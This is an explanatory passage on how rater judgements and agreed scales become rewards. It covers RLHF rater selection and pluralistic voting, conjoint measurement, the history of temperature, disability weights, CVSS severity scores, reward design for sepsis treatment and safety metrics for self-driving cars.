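| What raters do | Whom to choose | What disagreement means | How to combine answers |
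|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the designers' judgement to new cases | People who judge as the designers would | Error | Usually one label |
| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Usually error | Usually one label, such as the majority's |
| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Part of the answer | The share giving each answer |
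| Decide on behalf of the public | A random, representative group | A dispute to settle fairly | A rule that needs a moral justification |

OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of raters extending the designers' judgement. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured raters who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Removing raters for disagreeing would make no sense if they were meant to represent the public. Similarly, a high alpha is a good sign when raters are trying to identify a correct answer, but there is no reason to expect one when they represent people who want different things.

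Coyne doesn't discuss correcting scores, but the same distinction applies. If raters are judging whether a drug dose is right, the designer can remove differences in severity and give reliable raters more weight, because the aim is to find the truth. If A is a pharmacist and x is the more accurate answer, A's opinion may deserve to outweigh the other two. If the three are deciding how a chatbot should handle a political controversy, it would be unfair to give A's opinion more weight because A used larger numbers, and y should probably win. Partial pooling also works better when ratings serve as evidence than when raters have the authority to decide. It treats part of an unusual rater's difference from the average as chance, but a representative is entitled to unusual views.

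Coyne concludes that developers should train different qualities in different ways. Raters could provide evidence about accuracy and hold authority over political controversies, while the company decides on style. This would be expensive, and it leaves open how to weight accuracy against the other qualities. Coyne thinks raters gain authority only if they are a random or representative group and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. Paying a few people to label data meets neither condition.

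### Separate weights for each person

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists several recent methods that fit separate reward models to individuals or groups instead of a single model to everyone. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, keeps these models separate until the final decision. The method first learns a small set of reward functions that everyone shares, then learns each person's weights on them, which takes far less data than training a whole reward model per person. To answer a question, the system writes several candidate responses, a jury of these personal models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.

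Multiplying all of one person's weights by ten does not change how that person's model ranks the candidates, so it does not change their vote. The method therefore does not require comparing the strength of different people's preferences. The researchers in the heart-transplant study averaged their participants' weights, so their result depends on treating those weights as comparable. The drawback of voting is that a juror with a slight preference has as much influence as one with a great deal at stake.

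The designer also has to choose the voting rule. Freedman prefers instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes to each voter's next choice. Language models often write several nearly identical responses, which would split their supporters' votes under plurality voting. Instant-runoff voting avoids that problem, but no rule has every desirable property.

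Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. She set by hand their weights on six moral values, such as care, equality and respect for authority. Models fitted to these people's choices ranked 86% to 91% of pairs of new responses in the same order as the true weights did. Four voting rules usually chose the same response in seven of nine cases when all 30 jurors came from one century, but in only one of three when the jury was mixed. On a question about gender equality, plurality and instant-runoff voting usually chose one response for the mixed jury, while Borda count and a rule based on pairwise majorities usually chose another. Because the experiment used only three questions and simulated jurors, it can't show how often the choice of voting rule would change the chosen response among real people.

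## How scales agreed by panels are built and tested

Another way to settle differences between raters is to convene a panel once, have it agree on a number for every outcome, and publish the list for everyone to use. Public health researchers have such numbers for illnesses, and security engineers have them for software flaws. These numbers need testing before anyone can treat them as measurements.

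A scale agreed by a panel becomes a measurement to the extent that it passes the same tests as a quantity such as length. A tape measure and a laser work on different principles but give the same length. Distances add up, so if B is 2 metres past A and C is 3 metres past B on a straight line, C is 5 metres past A. Surveyors can also estimate the likely error in a reading and check that estimate by measuring again.

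### A consistency test that needs only a ranking

We can test differences in length by laying rods end to end, but we can't do that with illnesses. In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that we can use a ranking of outcomes to test the differences between them if the outcomes vary in two factors. Their theory is called conjoint measurement.

Suppose a rater ranks nine states of health from 1 (least bad) to 9 (worst):

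| | Walks freely | Walks with a stick | Cannot walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild pain | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Moderate pain | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Severe pain | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The ranking looks orderly, since more pain and less mobility always make a state worse. But no numbers for pain and mobility can be added together to reproduce it. Write a₁, a₂ and a₃ for the badness of the three levels of pain, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ for the three levels of mobility. Mild pain with a stick (3) is worse than moderate pain with free walking (2), so

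a₁ + b₂ > a₂ + b₁.

Moderate pain without walking (8) is worse than severe pain with a stick (7), so

a₂ + b₃ > a₃ + b₂.

If we add the two lines, a₂ and b₂ appear on both sides and cancel, leaving

a₁ + b₃ > a₃ + b₁.

Mild pain without walking should therefore be worse than severe pain with free walking, but the rater put them at 5 and 6 respectively. This ranking violates a condition called double cancellation.

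Luce and Tukey proved that if a ranking always satisfies double cancellation and meets some technical conditions, the levels of both factors can be given numbers whose sums reproduce the ranking. These numbers form interval scales with a common unit. Among other things, the technical conditions require levels fine enough that a change in one factor can match any change in the other.

People make mistakes when ranking, so a single violation may be noise, and a small table can pass by chance. A genuine failure rules out adding the two factors, though they might still combine in some other way. The test can therefore show that an additive scale is wrong, while simply asking people for numbers provides no such check. According to *Measurement Theory*, critics including Joel Michell argue that standard practice in psychological testing may not be enough to show that the attributes it scores are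 quantities.

### How temperature became measurable

A scale that starts from arbitrary choices can later become a measurement. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes how this happened with temperature in his book *Inventing Temperature*, and the lecture notes for NYU's *Inventing Temperature* reproduce many of the book's figures. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that every maker marked thermometers to their own standard. Makers later agreed on fixed points, such as melting ice at 0 and boiling water at 100, and divided the distance between them into equal steps.

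Thermometers filled with different liquids then agreed at both ends and disagreed everywhere else:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three columns rank the situations in the same order, so we cannot tell from the order which liquid has the right intervals. Knowing which liquid expands evenly with temperature would help, but finding that out seems to require a thermometer that is already correct.

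Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid this circularity in 1772 by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the temperature each mixture should have. On his scale, which ran from 0 to 80, an equal mixture should have been at 40. Mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he concluded that mercury was the best thermometer fluid. His calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton rejected that assumption in 1808, and nobody could test it without a thermometer they already trusted.

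In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of one type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test, because when an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of glass read 360.5°C and one made with another kind read 354°C. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C.

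Regnault's test needed almost no theory of heat, but passing it doesn't prove that air expands evenly. Two types of thermometer could each be consistent and still disagree. Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they rest on different assumptions. Chang makes this kind of point about the very hot furnaces of the potter Josiah Wedgwood. According to NYU's notes, the rival temperature standards were each poorly founded, and their main strength was that they agreed.

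William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature by the behaviour of an ideal heat engine, which does not depend on any particular substance. He and James Joule measured how far real gases depart from ideal ones, so that others could correct the air thermometer that had helped them start. Chang calls this use of an imperfect standard to build a better one "epistemic iteration". Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* stresses that the process never reaches a final proof, and that scientists must judge when agreement is good enough to build on.

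By the 2010s, physicists had determined the Boltzmann constant, which links temperature to energy, from the speed of sound in a gas, from a gas's electrical properties and from electrical noise in a resistor. The results agreed to within a few parts in a million.

### Disability weights from an expert panel

Health researchers have been trying to build a comparable scale for illness since the 1990s. The Global Burden of Disease study adds up the years of healthy life that a population loses, known as disability-adjusted life years. A death counts as all the years the person would otherwise have lived. An illness counts as its duration multiplied by a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (equivalent to death). Ten years with an illness weighted 0.2 therefore count as much as dying two years early.

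According to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*, the first large set of weights came from ten health experts, who used a method called the person trade-off to value 483 health states for the study's 1996 edition. A later Chinese panel used one version of the person trade-off question to value forms of chronic mountain sickness. *Burden of disease resulting from chronic mountain sickness* reports that the panel's nine experts judged how many people with a condition would have to return to perfect health for a year to bring the same social benefit as 1,000 healthy people living for a year.

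Suppose an expert answers 4,000. Curing one person for a year gains w, the disability weight, and a year of healthy life is worth 1. The two benefits are equal, so

4,000 × w = 1,000 × 1,

which gives a weight of 0.25.

The 1990s panel also answered another version of the question, in which they chose between prolonging the lives of healthy people and prolonging the lives of people with the condition. If n people with the condition count as much as 1,000 healthy people, then n × (1 − w) = 1,000, where w is the condition's weight. An expert who believes the weight is 0.25 should answer about 1,333.

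Many people would not, because they think someone who uses a wheelchair has as strong a claim to be kept alive as anyone else. They answer 1,000 or slightly more. An answer of 1,050 implies a weight of only 0.05, although the same person's answer to the other question may imply 0.25. One explanation is that the second question is about fairness as well as health.

The protocol required panel members to reconcile their two answers, so the match between them was not evidence that the scale was sound. Comparing the answers before they were reconciled could have been a good test. *The burden of disease and injury in the United States 1996* notes that the panel did the full exercise for only 22 indicator conditions. The panel then placed the remaining conditions by comparing them with those 22.

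*Asymmetries of Poverty*, which argues that the weights understate the harm of neglected tropical diseases, also criticizes the early panels, describing their participants as highly educated non-experts. *Estimating the effectiveness of a hospital's interventions in India* reports that other researchers found apparent inconsistencies in the weights and considered the weights for several injuries illogical.

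### Converting the public's comparisons into weights

For the 2010 edition, Joshua Salomon and colleagues replaced the panel with a survey of the public. They surveyed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 online. Respondents read short descriptions of two people with different health problems and said which person was healthier. The study, published in *The Lancet* in 2012, covered 220 health states.

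The conversion to weights has three steps:

1. A statistical model converts the comparisons into positions on a line, much as a reward model does, using the normal curve.
2. The line has no natural zero or unit, so some online respondents also answered a different question. They compared a programme that prevents 1,000 rapid deaths with one that prevents a larger number of cases of a lasting illness. Their answers give weights between 0 and 1 for a subset of the states.
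3. The researchers fit a curve that links positions on the line to those weights, and use it to convert all the other positions.

In the last step, they assumed that the log odds of the weight rise in a straight line with the position:

log(w / (1 − w)) = a + b × position.

Suppose three states lie at −1, 0 and 1 on the line, and the fit gives a = −1 and b = 1.5. The weights are then 0.08, 0.27 and 0.62. A straight-line conversion with the same two end values would give the middle state a weight of 0.35. Both conversions use the same comparisons, so the middle state's weight depends on which one the researchers choose.

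The question about the two programmes is itself a person trade-off. If preventing 4,000 cases of an illness is as good as preventing 1,000 deaths, the weight is again 0.25. The new method therefore still uses a form of the question critics had disliked, but only to set the scale. Salomon and colleagues asked it only online, so the people they surveyed in Tanzania or Bangladesh had no influence on how the scale was set.

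### What changed between revisions

Countries largely agreed about the comparisons. Each survey's results correlated at 0.9 or higher with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. The pool included each country's own answers, which raises these figures somewhat.

The new weights matched the old ones less well, with a correlation of 0.70. The weight for blindness fell from about 0.6 to 0.195. The question had changed, so this need not mean that the expert panel had made a mistake. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* explains that the 1996 weights were meant to reflect how much society values preventing a condition. The 2010 survey asked who was healthier, and someone can consider blindness a serious loss without considering a blind person unhealthy.

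The next revision, for the 2013 edition, added the answers of 30,660 people in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, bringing the total to more than 60,000. Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015) report this survey in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*. The 2015 edition used weights for 235 health states from these surveys, according to *The burden of mental disorders in the Eastern Mediterranean region, 1990–2015*.

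Most weights changed little in this revision, and blindness moved only to 0.187. But complete hearing loss went from 0.033 to 0.215 after the researchers revised its description. Being deaf had not become more than six times as bad in three years, so an estimate of the error in a weight should include the effect of wording. The usual uncertainty intervals mostly reflect which people happened to take part. A larger sample reduces only that part of the error, even one as large as the 37,318 people in Japan whom Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) questioned for *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*

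Patients could provide a more independent check. Gabbe, Lyons and colleagues (2016), in *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort*, derived weights from 29,770 injured people's reports of their own health on a standard questionnaire, the EQ-5D. This replaces imagined injuries with real ones, but somebody still has to decide how bad each pattern of answers is. Most published values for EQ-5D answers come from asking people to make hypothetical trade-offs.

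### Why agreement on order is not enough

A high correlation between countries is good evidence that they rank illnesses in a similar order, but much weaker evidence that they agree on the intervals between them. If one country gives five illnesses weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.01, 0.04, 0.09, 0.16 and 0.25, the order is identical and the correlation is 0.98, even though the intervals differ.

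A health ministry might have to choose between preventing ten cases of the mildest state and preventing one case of the worst, with every case lasting a year. Under the first set of weights, preventing the ten mild cases saves 1.0 healthy years and preventing the severe case saves 0.5, so the ministry should prevent the mild ones. Under the second set, the savings are 0.1 and 0.25, so it should prevent the severe one. Burden-of-disease figures are calculated by multiplying weights by numbers of patients, so errors in small weights matter a great deal when millions of people have the condition.

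Fixing full health at 0 and death at 1 does not determine the spacing between them, just as fixing the freezing and boiling points of water did not determine the spacing on the thermometers. In the surveys, the spacing depends on how often respondents disagree and how their answers are converted to weights. If people make more errors with unfamiliar conditions, for example, those conditions will seem closer together than they should.

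In 2013 the health economist Erik Nord argued that the meaning of the new weights was unclear and that Salomon and colleagues had overstated international agreement. A stronger test would compare the intervals directly, either by deriving a separate conversion to the 0–1 scale in each country or by checking double cancellation with states that combine several levels of pain and mobility. The existing surveys, in which respondents compare whole descriptions, were not designed for that.

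### Three ways to value a state of health

Health economists also ask individuals to value their own possible futures, usually with one of three methods:

- The standard gamble finds the indifference point between living in the state for certain and a risky treatment that brings either full health or death. The probability of full health at that point is the state's value.
- In the time trade-off, the person chooses between ten years in the state and a shorter time in full health. *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers* describes how interviewers vary the shorter time until the two are equally attractive, then divide it by ten. An answer of seven years gives a value of 0.7.
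- With a rating scale, also called a visual analogue scale, the person marks the state on a line between best and worst. Nothing has to be given up.

Researchers can test whether a person has a single value for a health state by measuring it in several ways. In *Testing the feasibility of eliciting preferences for health states from adolescents*, each participant valued four states with a rating scale, a modified time trade-off and a standard gamble. The three methods should agree if there is a single value, but in comparisons of this kind the standard gamble usually gives the highest values and the rating scale the lowest.

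The gaps are large enough to affect decisions. George Torrance, who compared the methods in the 1970s, found that he could convert average ratings into time trade-off values with the curve

trade-off value = 1 − (1 − rating)^1.6.

A state rated 0.5 then has a trade-off value of 0.67. A treatment that restores full health for ten years would gain 5 healthy years using the rating and 3.3 using the trade-off value.

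Part of the difference comes from how researchers set up the rating scale. In the adolescent study, participants put their favourite of the four states at the top of the line and their least favourite at the bottom. A state's position therefore depends on the other states in the set, much as a route's score depended on the other routes available. People's habits in using the scale also matter. Essink-Bot, Stuifbergen and colleagues (2007) had 212 people value six states with a rating scale and two forms of time trade-off. They state their conclusion in the title, *Individual differences in the use of the response scale determine valuations of hypothetical health states*.

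One view is that there is a true value and each method misses it in a known way. The time trade-off assumes that every year of life counts equally. If each later year counts 5% less than the one before, someone who treats seven healthy years as equal to ten years in the state really values the state at

(1 − 0.95⁷) / (1 − 0.95¹⁰) = 0.75,

instead of 0.70. The standard gamble assumes that people treat probabilities at face value, but most are especially afraid of a small chance of death. Suppose the same person refuses any treatment with more than a 15% risk of death, because a 15% risk feels like 25%. The raw value is 0.85 and the corrected value is 0.75. The two methods now agree, just as corrected gas thermometers do.

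The other view is that there is no single value to find. As Slovic argued, people may construct their answers from whatever the question emphasises, whether risk, time or a position on a line. If so, correcting the answers until they match only hides the disagreement.

Fixing the corrections in advance is the way to tell these views apart. In the example, the match proves nothing, because I could reconcile any two numbers by choosing a suitable discount rate and level of risk aversion.

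Researchers could properly test the methods by measuring each person's discounting and attitude to risk in separate tasks, then checking whether the corrected values agree for new states of health. Until the methods pass this test, a published value should come with the name of the method that produced it. None of them has become standard. *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble* (Morimoto and Fukui, 2007) reviewed 164 articles, in which the time trade-off accounted for 40% of uses, the rating scale for 31% and the standard gamble for 29%.

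### How a committee built the vulnerability score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Companies use it to help decide which flaws to fix first. A scorer answers eight multiple-choice questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network and whether the attack requires a user to do something. A formula turns the answers into a score, and scores of 9 or more count as critical.

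*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) describes where the formula for version 3 of the system came from. Members of the committee that maintains the system sorted a set of real flaws into five levels of severity and gave each level a range of scores. They then hired mathematicians to find an equation that put each flaw in its range. No equation fitted perfectly, so the committee published an "acceptable deviation" of 0.5 points. The specification doesn't explain the equation's constants, or why one of its terms is raised to the 15th power.

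The formula is therefore a summary of expert opinion. To see how well it summarizes that opinion, Mell and colleagues asked 12 committee members to compare 66 common types of flaw, which cover 90% of the entries in the main American database. The experts could call one type equal to another, more severe or much more severe. On average, two experts disagreed about 22.5% of pairs and ranked the flaws in opposite orders in 14.4%.

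One expert whose answers differed unusually often from the others' repeated the whole exercise and gave different answers for 27.9% of pairs. Another expert had ranked everything backwards, which the researchers noticed only because the result differed so much from everyone else's.

Mell and colleagues combined the 12 rankings by a voting procedure and found the scores closest to the official ones that fitted the combined ranking. The official scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. They conclude that the equation represents the committee's opinion well. That seems right for the order of the scores, but the test is a weak check on the intervals between them, because many different spacings fit the same ranking and the researchers chose the one nearest to the official scores. The experts also belonged to the committee whose scale they were testing, so their agreement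 can't show that a flaw with a score of 8 does more damage than one with a score of 6.

### How consistently people use the score

Even a perfect formula works only if people answer its questions consistently. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) had 196 people each score four of eight security problems. The participants used CVSS at work and had an average of 6.5 years of experience with it.

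One problem was a web page on which an attacker had stored malicious code that runs in every visitor's browser. The official guidance treats visiting the page as an action by the user, but only 58% of participants did. They also had to say whether the damage spreads beyond the faulty component, a question called scope. About 60% said no, and the official answer is yes. For a typical flaw of this kind, with the other six answers held fixed, the formula gives these scores:

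| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| User must act | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| User need not act | 6.5 | 7.2 |

Two disputed answers can therefore raise the same flaw's score by 1.8 points, from medium to high severity. Agreement on scope was close to chance for all five problems where the researchers examined it.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their problems again. Wunder and colleagues report that 68% of these participants changed the severity level of at least one problem. Across all the individual ratings, 43% changed level.

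The researchers deliberately picked problems and questions that experts found contentious, so ordinary flaws probably produce less disagreement. But they chose common types of flaw, including the top three in a 2022 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses.

Years of experience made no detectable difference to accuracy. Neither did attending the official training course, although too few participants had taken it for this to be a strong result. People who consulted the documentation while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read it. One participant admitted deciding that the severity was low and then choosing an answer arbitrarily to force a low score.

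Version 4.0, from 2023, dropped the question about scope and changed how scores are derived. According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the designers grouped 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 sets, had experts compare examples from the sets, and calculated an order from the comparisons. Experts then chose where in that order each severity level would begin, to keep the levels compatible with the old ones. The scores still run from 0 to 10 with one decimal place, although the evidence behind them is a ranking. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws, reports only the severity level in its own implementation, *CVSS v4*.

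## Agreed scores and measured quantities used as rewards

Designers who distrust agreed scales often base a reward on something an instrument can measure, but they still have to decide what each unit is worth. For example, laboratories can check each other's readings of blood lactate, which tends to rise when tissues lack oxygen. But no instrument can show how much extra risk of death is worth accepting to lower it from 4 to 3 millimoles per litre, or whether a fall from 10 to 9 is equally valuable.

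### Survival as a reward in sepsis

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Besides antibiotics, doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the doses. Several research groups have trained policies to recommend doses, using only hospital records of what doctors did and what then happened to the patients. The policies typically choose one of five levels of each treatment every four hours.

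In *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017), Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues gave a reward of +15 if the patient survived the hospital stay, −15 if not, and 0 at every earlier step. They estimated that their policy could reduce hospital mortality by up to 3.6 percentage points, from 13.7%. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues rewarded survival for 90 days, with returns between −100 and +100. Using 100 instead of 15 doesn't affect which policy is best, because it only changes the unit.

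The cut-off date matters because a patient who goes home and dies on day 60 counts as a success under a reward based on hospital deaths and a failure under one based on deaths within 90 days. Raghu and colleagues chose hospital deaths because many things missing from the records can affect a patient over three months. Researchers can count deaths exactly under either rule, but they can't choose between the rules by counting.

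In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues defended the 90-day reward against Jeter and colleagues, who wanted more attention to short-term goals such as avoiding low blood pressure. Komorowski's group argued that improving short-term readings can worsen long-term survival. They cited a 2000 trial of mechanical ventilation in which smaller breaths lowered patients' blood oxygen at first but reduced deaths from 40% to 31%. A reward based on early blood oxygen would have favoured the treatment under which more patients died.

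Survival as a reward gives only one piece of feedback for a long series of decisions. A robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite good treatment, so working out which doses helped takes a lot of data.

### Adding organ failure and lactate

To provide earlier feedback, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, added rewards for changes in lactate and in the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA). SOFA grades six organ systems from 0 to 4, so the worst total is 24. The reward for each step before the last was

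r = −0.025 × (1 if SOFA is unchanged and above 0, otherwise 0) − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1. The last step brought +15 if the patient survived intensive care and −15 if not. The team tried several sets of constants and chose these to keep the intermediate rewards from eclipsing the final one. That is a reason to keep them small, but it doesn't determine how much a SOFA point should count against lactate.

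If lactate is measured in millimoles per litre, a rise of 1 lowers the reward by 2 × tanh(1), or 1.52, about as much as a rise of 12 SOFA points. The rewards for survival and death differ by 30, so, ignoring discounting, a one-point rise in SOFA is equivalent to a drop of 0.4 percentage points in the chance of survival, and a lactate rise of 1 is equivalent to a drop of about 5. *Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury* uses −0.3 per SOFA point, +50 for survival and −50 for death, which makes a one-point rise in SOFA equivalent to a drop of 0.3 percentage points in the chance of survival.

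The tanh also gives a policy a net reward when lactate rises quickly and then falls slowly back to its starting level. If lactate jumps by 5 in one step, the penalty is 2.0, but if it then falls by 1 in each of the next five steps, the rewards add up to 7.6. The net gain is 5.6, more than a third of the reward for survival. Changes in SOFA cancel over a round trip like this, as in potential-based shaping. The tanh's cap also makes the reward depend on the unit. In milligrams per decilitre, the same lactate changes would be nine times as large, and most would reach the cap.

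*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) keeps all three constants, along with the ±15, and adds a penalty of 10 for violating treatment guidelines. It then multiplies the total by 0.1 and clips it to the range from −2 to 2. Leaving aside the intermediate rewards, a patient who dies after a violation has a total of −25, which becomes −2.5 after scaling and −2 after clipping, so clipping removes half of the penalty for the violation.

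Other intensive-care rewards depend just as much on a chosen exchange rate:

- *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) gives mortality ten times the weight of pain, so that a death outweighs any possible relief. This holds for a certain death but not for a risk of death. If each term counted once per patient, relieving the worst possible pain would justify a 10-point increase in the percentage risk of dying.
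- *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) rewards days off the ventilator, which are easy to count. When the reward came only at the end, results were highly sensitive to its weight. A high weight made the short-term rewards irrelevant, and with a low one the agent failed to connect the outcome with its early decisions.

### What a SOFA point represents

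*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) prefers the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score to mortality as a reward because SOFA gives an immediate assessment. SOFA is an agreed scale built partly from measured quantities. According to *Interpretable Recalibration of a Sequential Organ Failure Assessment–Derived Score*, experts set its thresholds and points by consensus in 1996, without estimating them from patients' outcomes.

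The blood-clotting part of the score, for example, rises from 1 point to 2 when the platelet count drops below 100,000 per microlitre. A fall from 101,000 to 99,000 adds a point, while a fall from 149,000 to 101,000 adds nothing. *TECM* (2025) calls the stepped score too crude for a reward and replaces the steps with smooth curves. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) also smooths the score. Smoothing removes the jumps but keeps the experts' spacing of the points, so a point for clotting still counts as much as a point for consciousness.

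SOFA also partly records what doctors do. A patient with low blood pressure and no vasopressor gets 1 point for circulation, but a patient on noradrenaline, a common vasopressor, gets 3 or 4. Stopping the drug can therefore improve the score while the patient's blood pressure falls. Under the 2017 reward, going from 3 points to 1 earns 0.25, although a rise in lactate could cancel that. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL* adds a further penalty for vasopressors. It also sets a safety limit on lactate instead of including it in the reward, so the policy cannot offset dangerous lactate with a better SOFA score.

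### How the learned treatments differed

The policy rewarded for 90-day survival gave more vasopressors and less fluid than doctors did. The policy rewarded on SOFA and lactate used vasopressors sparingly, much as doctors did, except in the sickest patients, for whom there were few records. The two projects also differed in their data and algorithms, so the reward may not explain the difference in treatment.

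Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*. They trained the same algorithm with four rewards on records of 25,370 intensive-care stays. One reward used survival alone. Another added SOFA and lactate, and a third added NEWS2, an early-warning score based on vital signs. For the fourth, a language model read each patient's discharge summary and rated the course of the illness from 1 to 5, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the ratings into rewards. On 150 summaries, the language model agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

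Tan and colleagues measured how far doctors' doses were from each policy's recommendations. For the survival, SOFA-lactate and discharge-summary policies, patients whose doses were one standard deviation further from the recommendations had about 1.6 times the odds of dying. Adding SOFA and lactate therefore made no visible difference on this test. Distance from the discharge-summary policy had the strongest link with days free of organ support, and that policy recommended gentler treatment than the policies trained on outcomes.

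Tan and colleagues suggest that their policy achieves good results with less treatment, but they stress that these findings are associations. When a policy recommends low doses, high doses necessarily differ more from its recommendations, so a link between that difference and heavy treatment is partly a result of what the policy recommends. Doctors also give more drugs to patients who are getting worse, and adjusting for how sick patients were at the start doesn't remove that effect.

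The discharge-summary ratings also use an agreed scale with equal steps, so the step from death after a long illness (2) to survival with severe complications (3) counts as much as the step from partial recovery (4) to good recovery (5).

*medR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards based on survival, on SOFA and on both, using records of 7,501 sepsis patients. Among survivors, the policy trained on survival chose the same action as the doctors 25.4% of the time, and the other two each did so 27.5% of the time. The survival policy also had the lowest estimated return, −45.3, compared with −13.1 for SOFA and −17.7 for the combination. But Xu and colleagues calculated these returns with a separate reward written by a language model, so the returns show how well each policy suits that reward rather than which would save more patients.

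Xu and colleagues also argue that combined rewards encourage an agent to keep a patient stable without helping them recover, which they call reward hacking. As evidence, they report that such rewards correlate poorly with a measure of improvement per dose. This shows that the incentive may exist, but not that a policy behaved this way.

All these comparisons rely on old records, because nobody can ethically try untested policies on patients. A common method, weighted importance sampling, gives most weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the policy would have. Jeter and colleagues found that under this method, giving no drugs usually scored better than the doctors' treatment. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the estimate for giving no drugs uses only untreated patients, who are the healthiest, and that their own policy did not benefit in the same way because it recommended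 plenty of drugs. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a test in a simulator, where researchers could run the learned policy and measure its true return. That return was much lower than the estimates from records had suggested.

### Miles per disengagement, collision and death

Driving also has plenty of measurable quantities that make poor rewards. Abouelazm and colleagues found that many researchers reward speed or distance travelled as a stand-in for progress, so a car can earn reward by driving away from its destination. Developers and regulators often judge safety by how far a car travels between failures, but the result depends on what counts as a failure:

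| Measure | What it counts | What it omits | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles per disengagement | Times when the system fails or a test driver takes over for safety | Mistakes that nobody interrupts, and how dangerous each one was | Test on easy roads, or tell drivers to wait longer before taking over |
| Miles per collision | Contacts with vehicles, people or objects, above a reporting threshold | Severity, blame and near misses | Leave out minor contacts, or brake so sharply that other drivers crash into each other |
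| Miles per death | Deaths in crashes, usually within 30 days | Injuries, damage and near misses | Drive only on slow streets |

Suppose a car needs a takeover once every 10,000 miles on motorways and once every 500 miles in city centres. If 10% of its miles are in cities, it averages about 3,400 miles per disengagement. If the company cuts that share to 1%, the average rises to about 8,400, although the software hasn't changed.

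Collisions are closer to what people care about, but comparisons with human drivers are hard. A self-driving car's sensors can record every scrape, while the police never hear about many minor crashes by human drivers. The comparison makes the self-driving car look worse than it is unless it counts the same kinds of crash for both.

Deaths are the hardest of the three to hide or redefine, but they are too rare to guide training. American drivers travel roughly 80 million miles per death. To show with 95% confidence that a car is at least that safe, a company would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death, and start again after any important software change.

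A reward also has to weigh safety against the other goals of a trip. Knox and colleagues list several, including progress, travel time, fuel, wear on the vehicle, obeying the law, passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. Miles per collision doesn't measure how many minutes of delay are worth accepting to avoid a collision.

### Money as a common unit

Knox and colleagues propose expressing rewards for driving in a currency. Fuel and repairs already have prices, and economists estimate the value of travel time from what people pay to save it. Each weight is then a price that someone can check separately. Unlike a swing weight, it doesn't change when the range of options changes.

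Deaths and injuries have no market price, but people accept small risks for money. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one has an extra annual risk of death of 1 in 10,000 and pays $1,200 more a year. Among 10,000 workers in the riskier job, we should expect one extra death a year, and together they receive an extra $12 million. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life:

value of a statistical life = extra pay / extra risk = $1,200 / 0.0001 = $12 million.

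Economists apply the same calculation to the extra money people pay for a safer car or other safety equipment. Jobs differ in many ways besides risk, so researchers use statistical models to separate the effect of danger from the effects of skill, location and working conditions. The results depend on how well the models separate these effects, how much workers know about the risks and who is in the sample.

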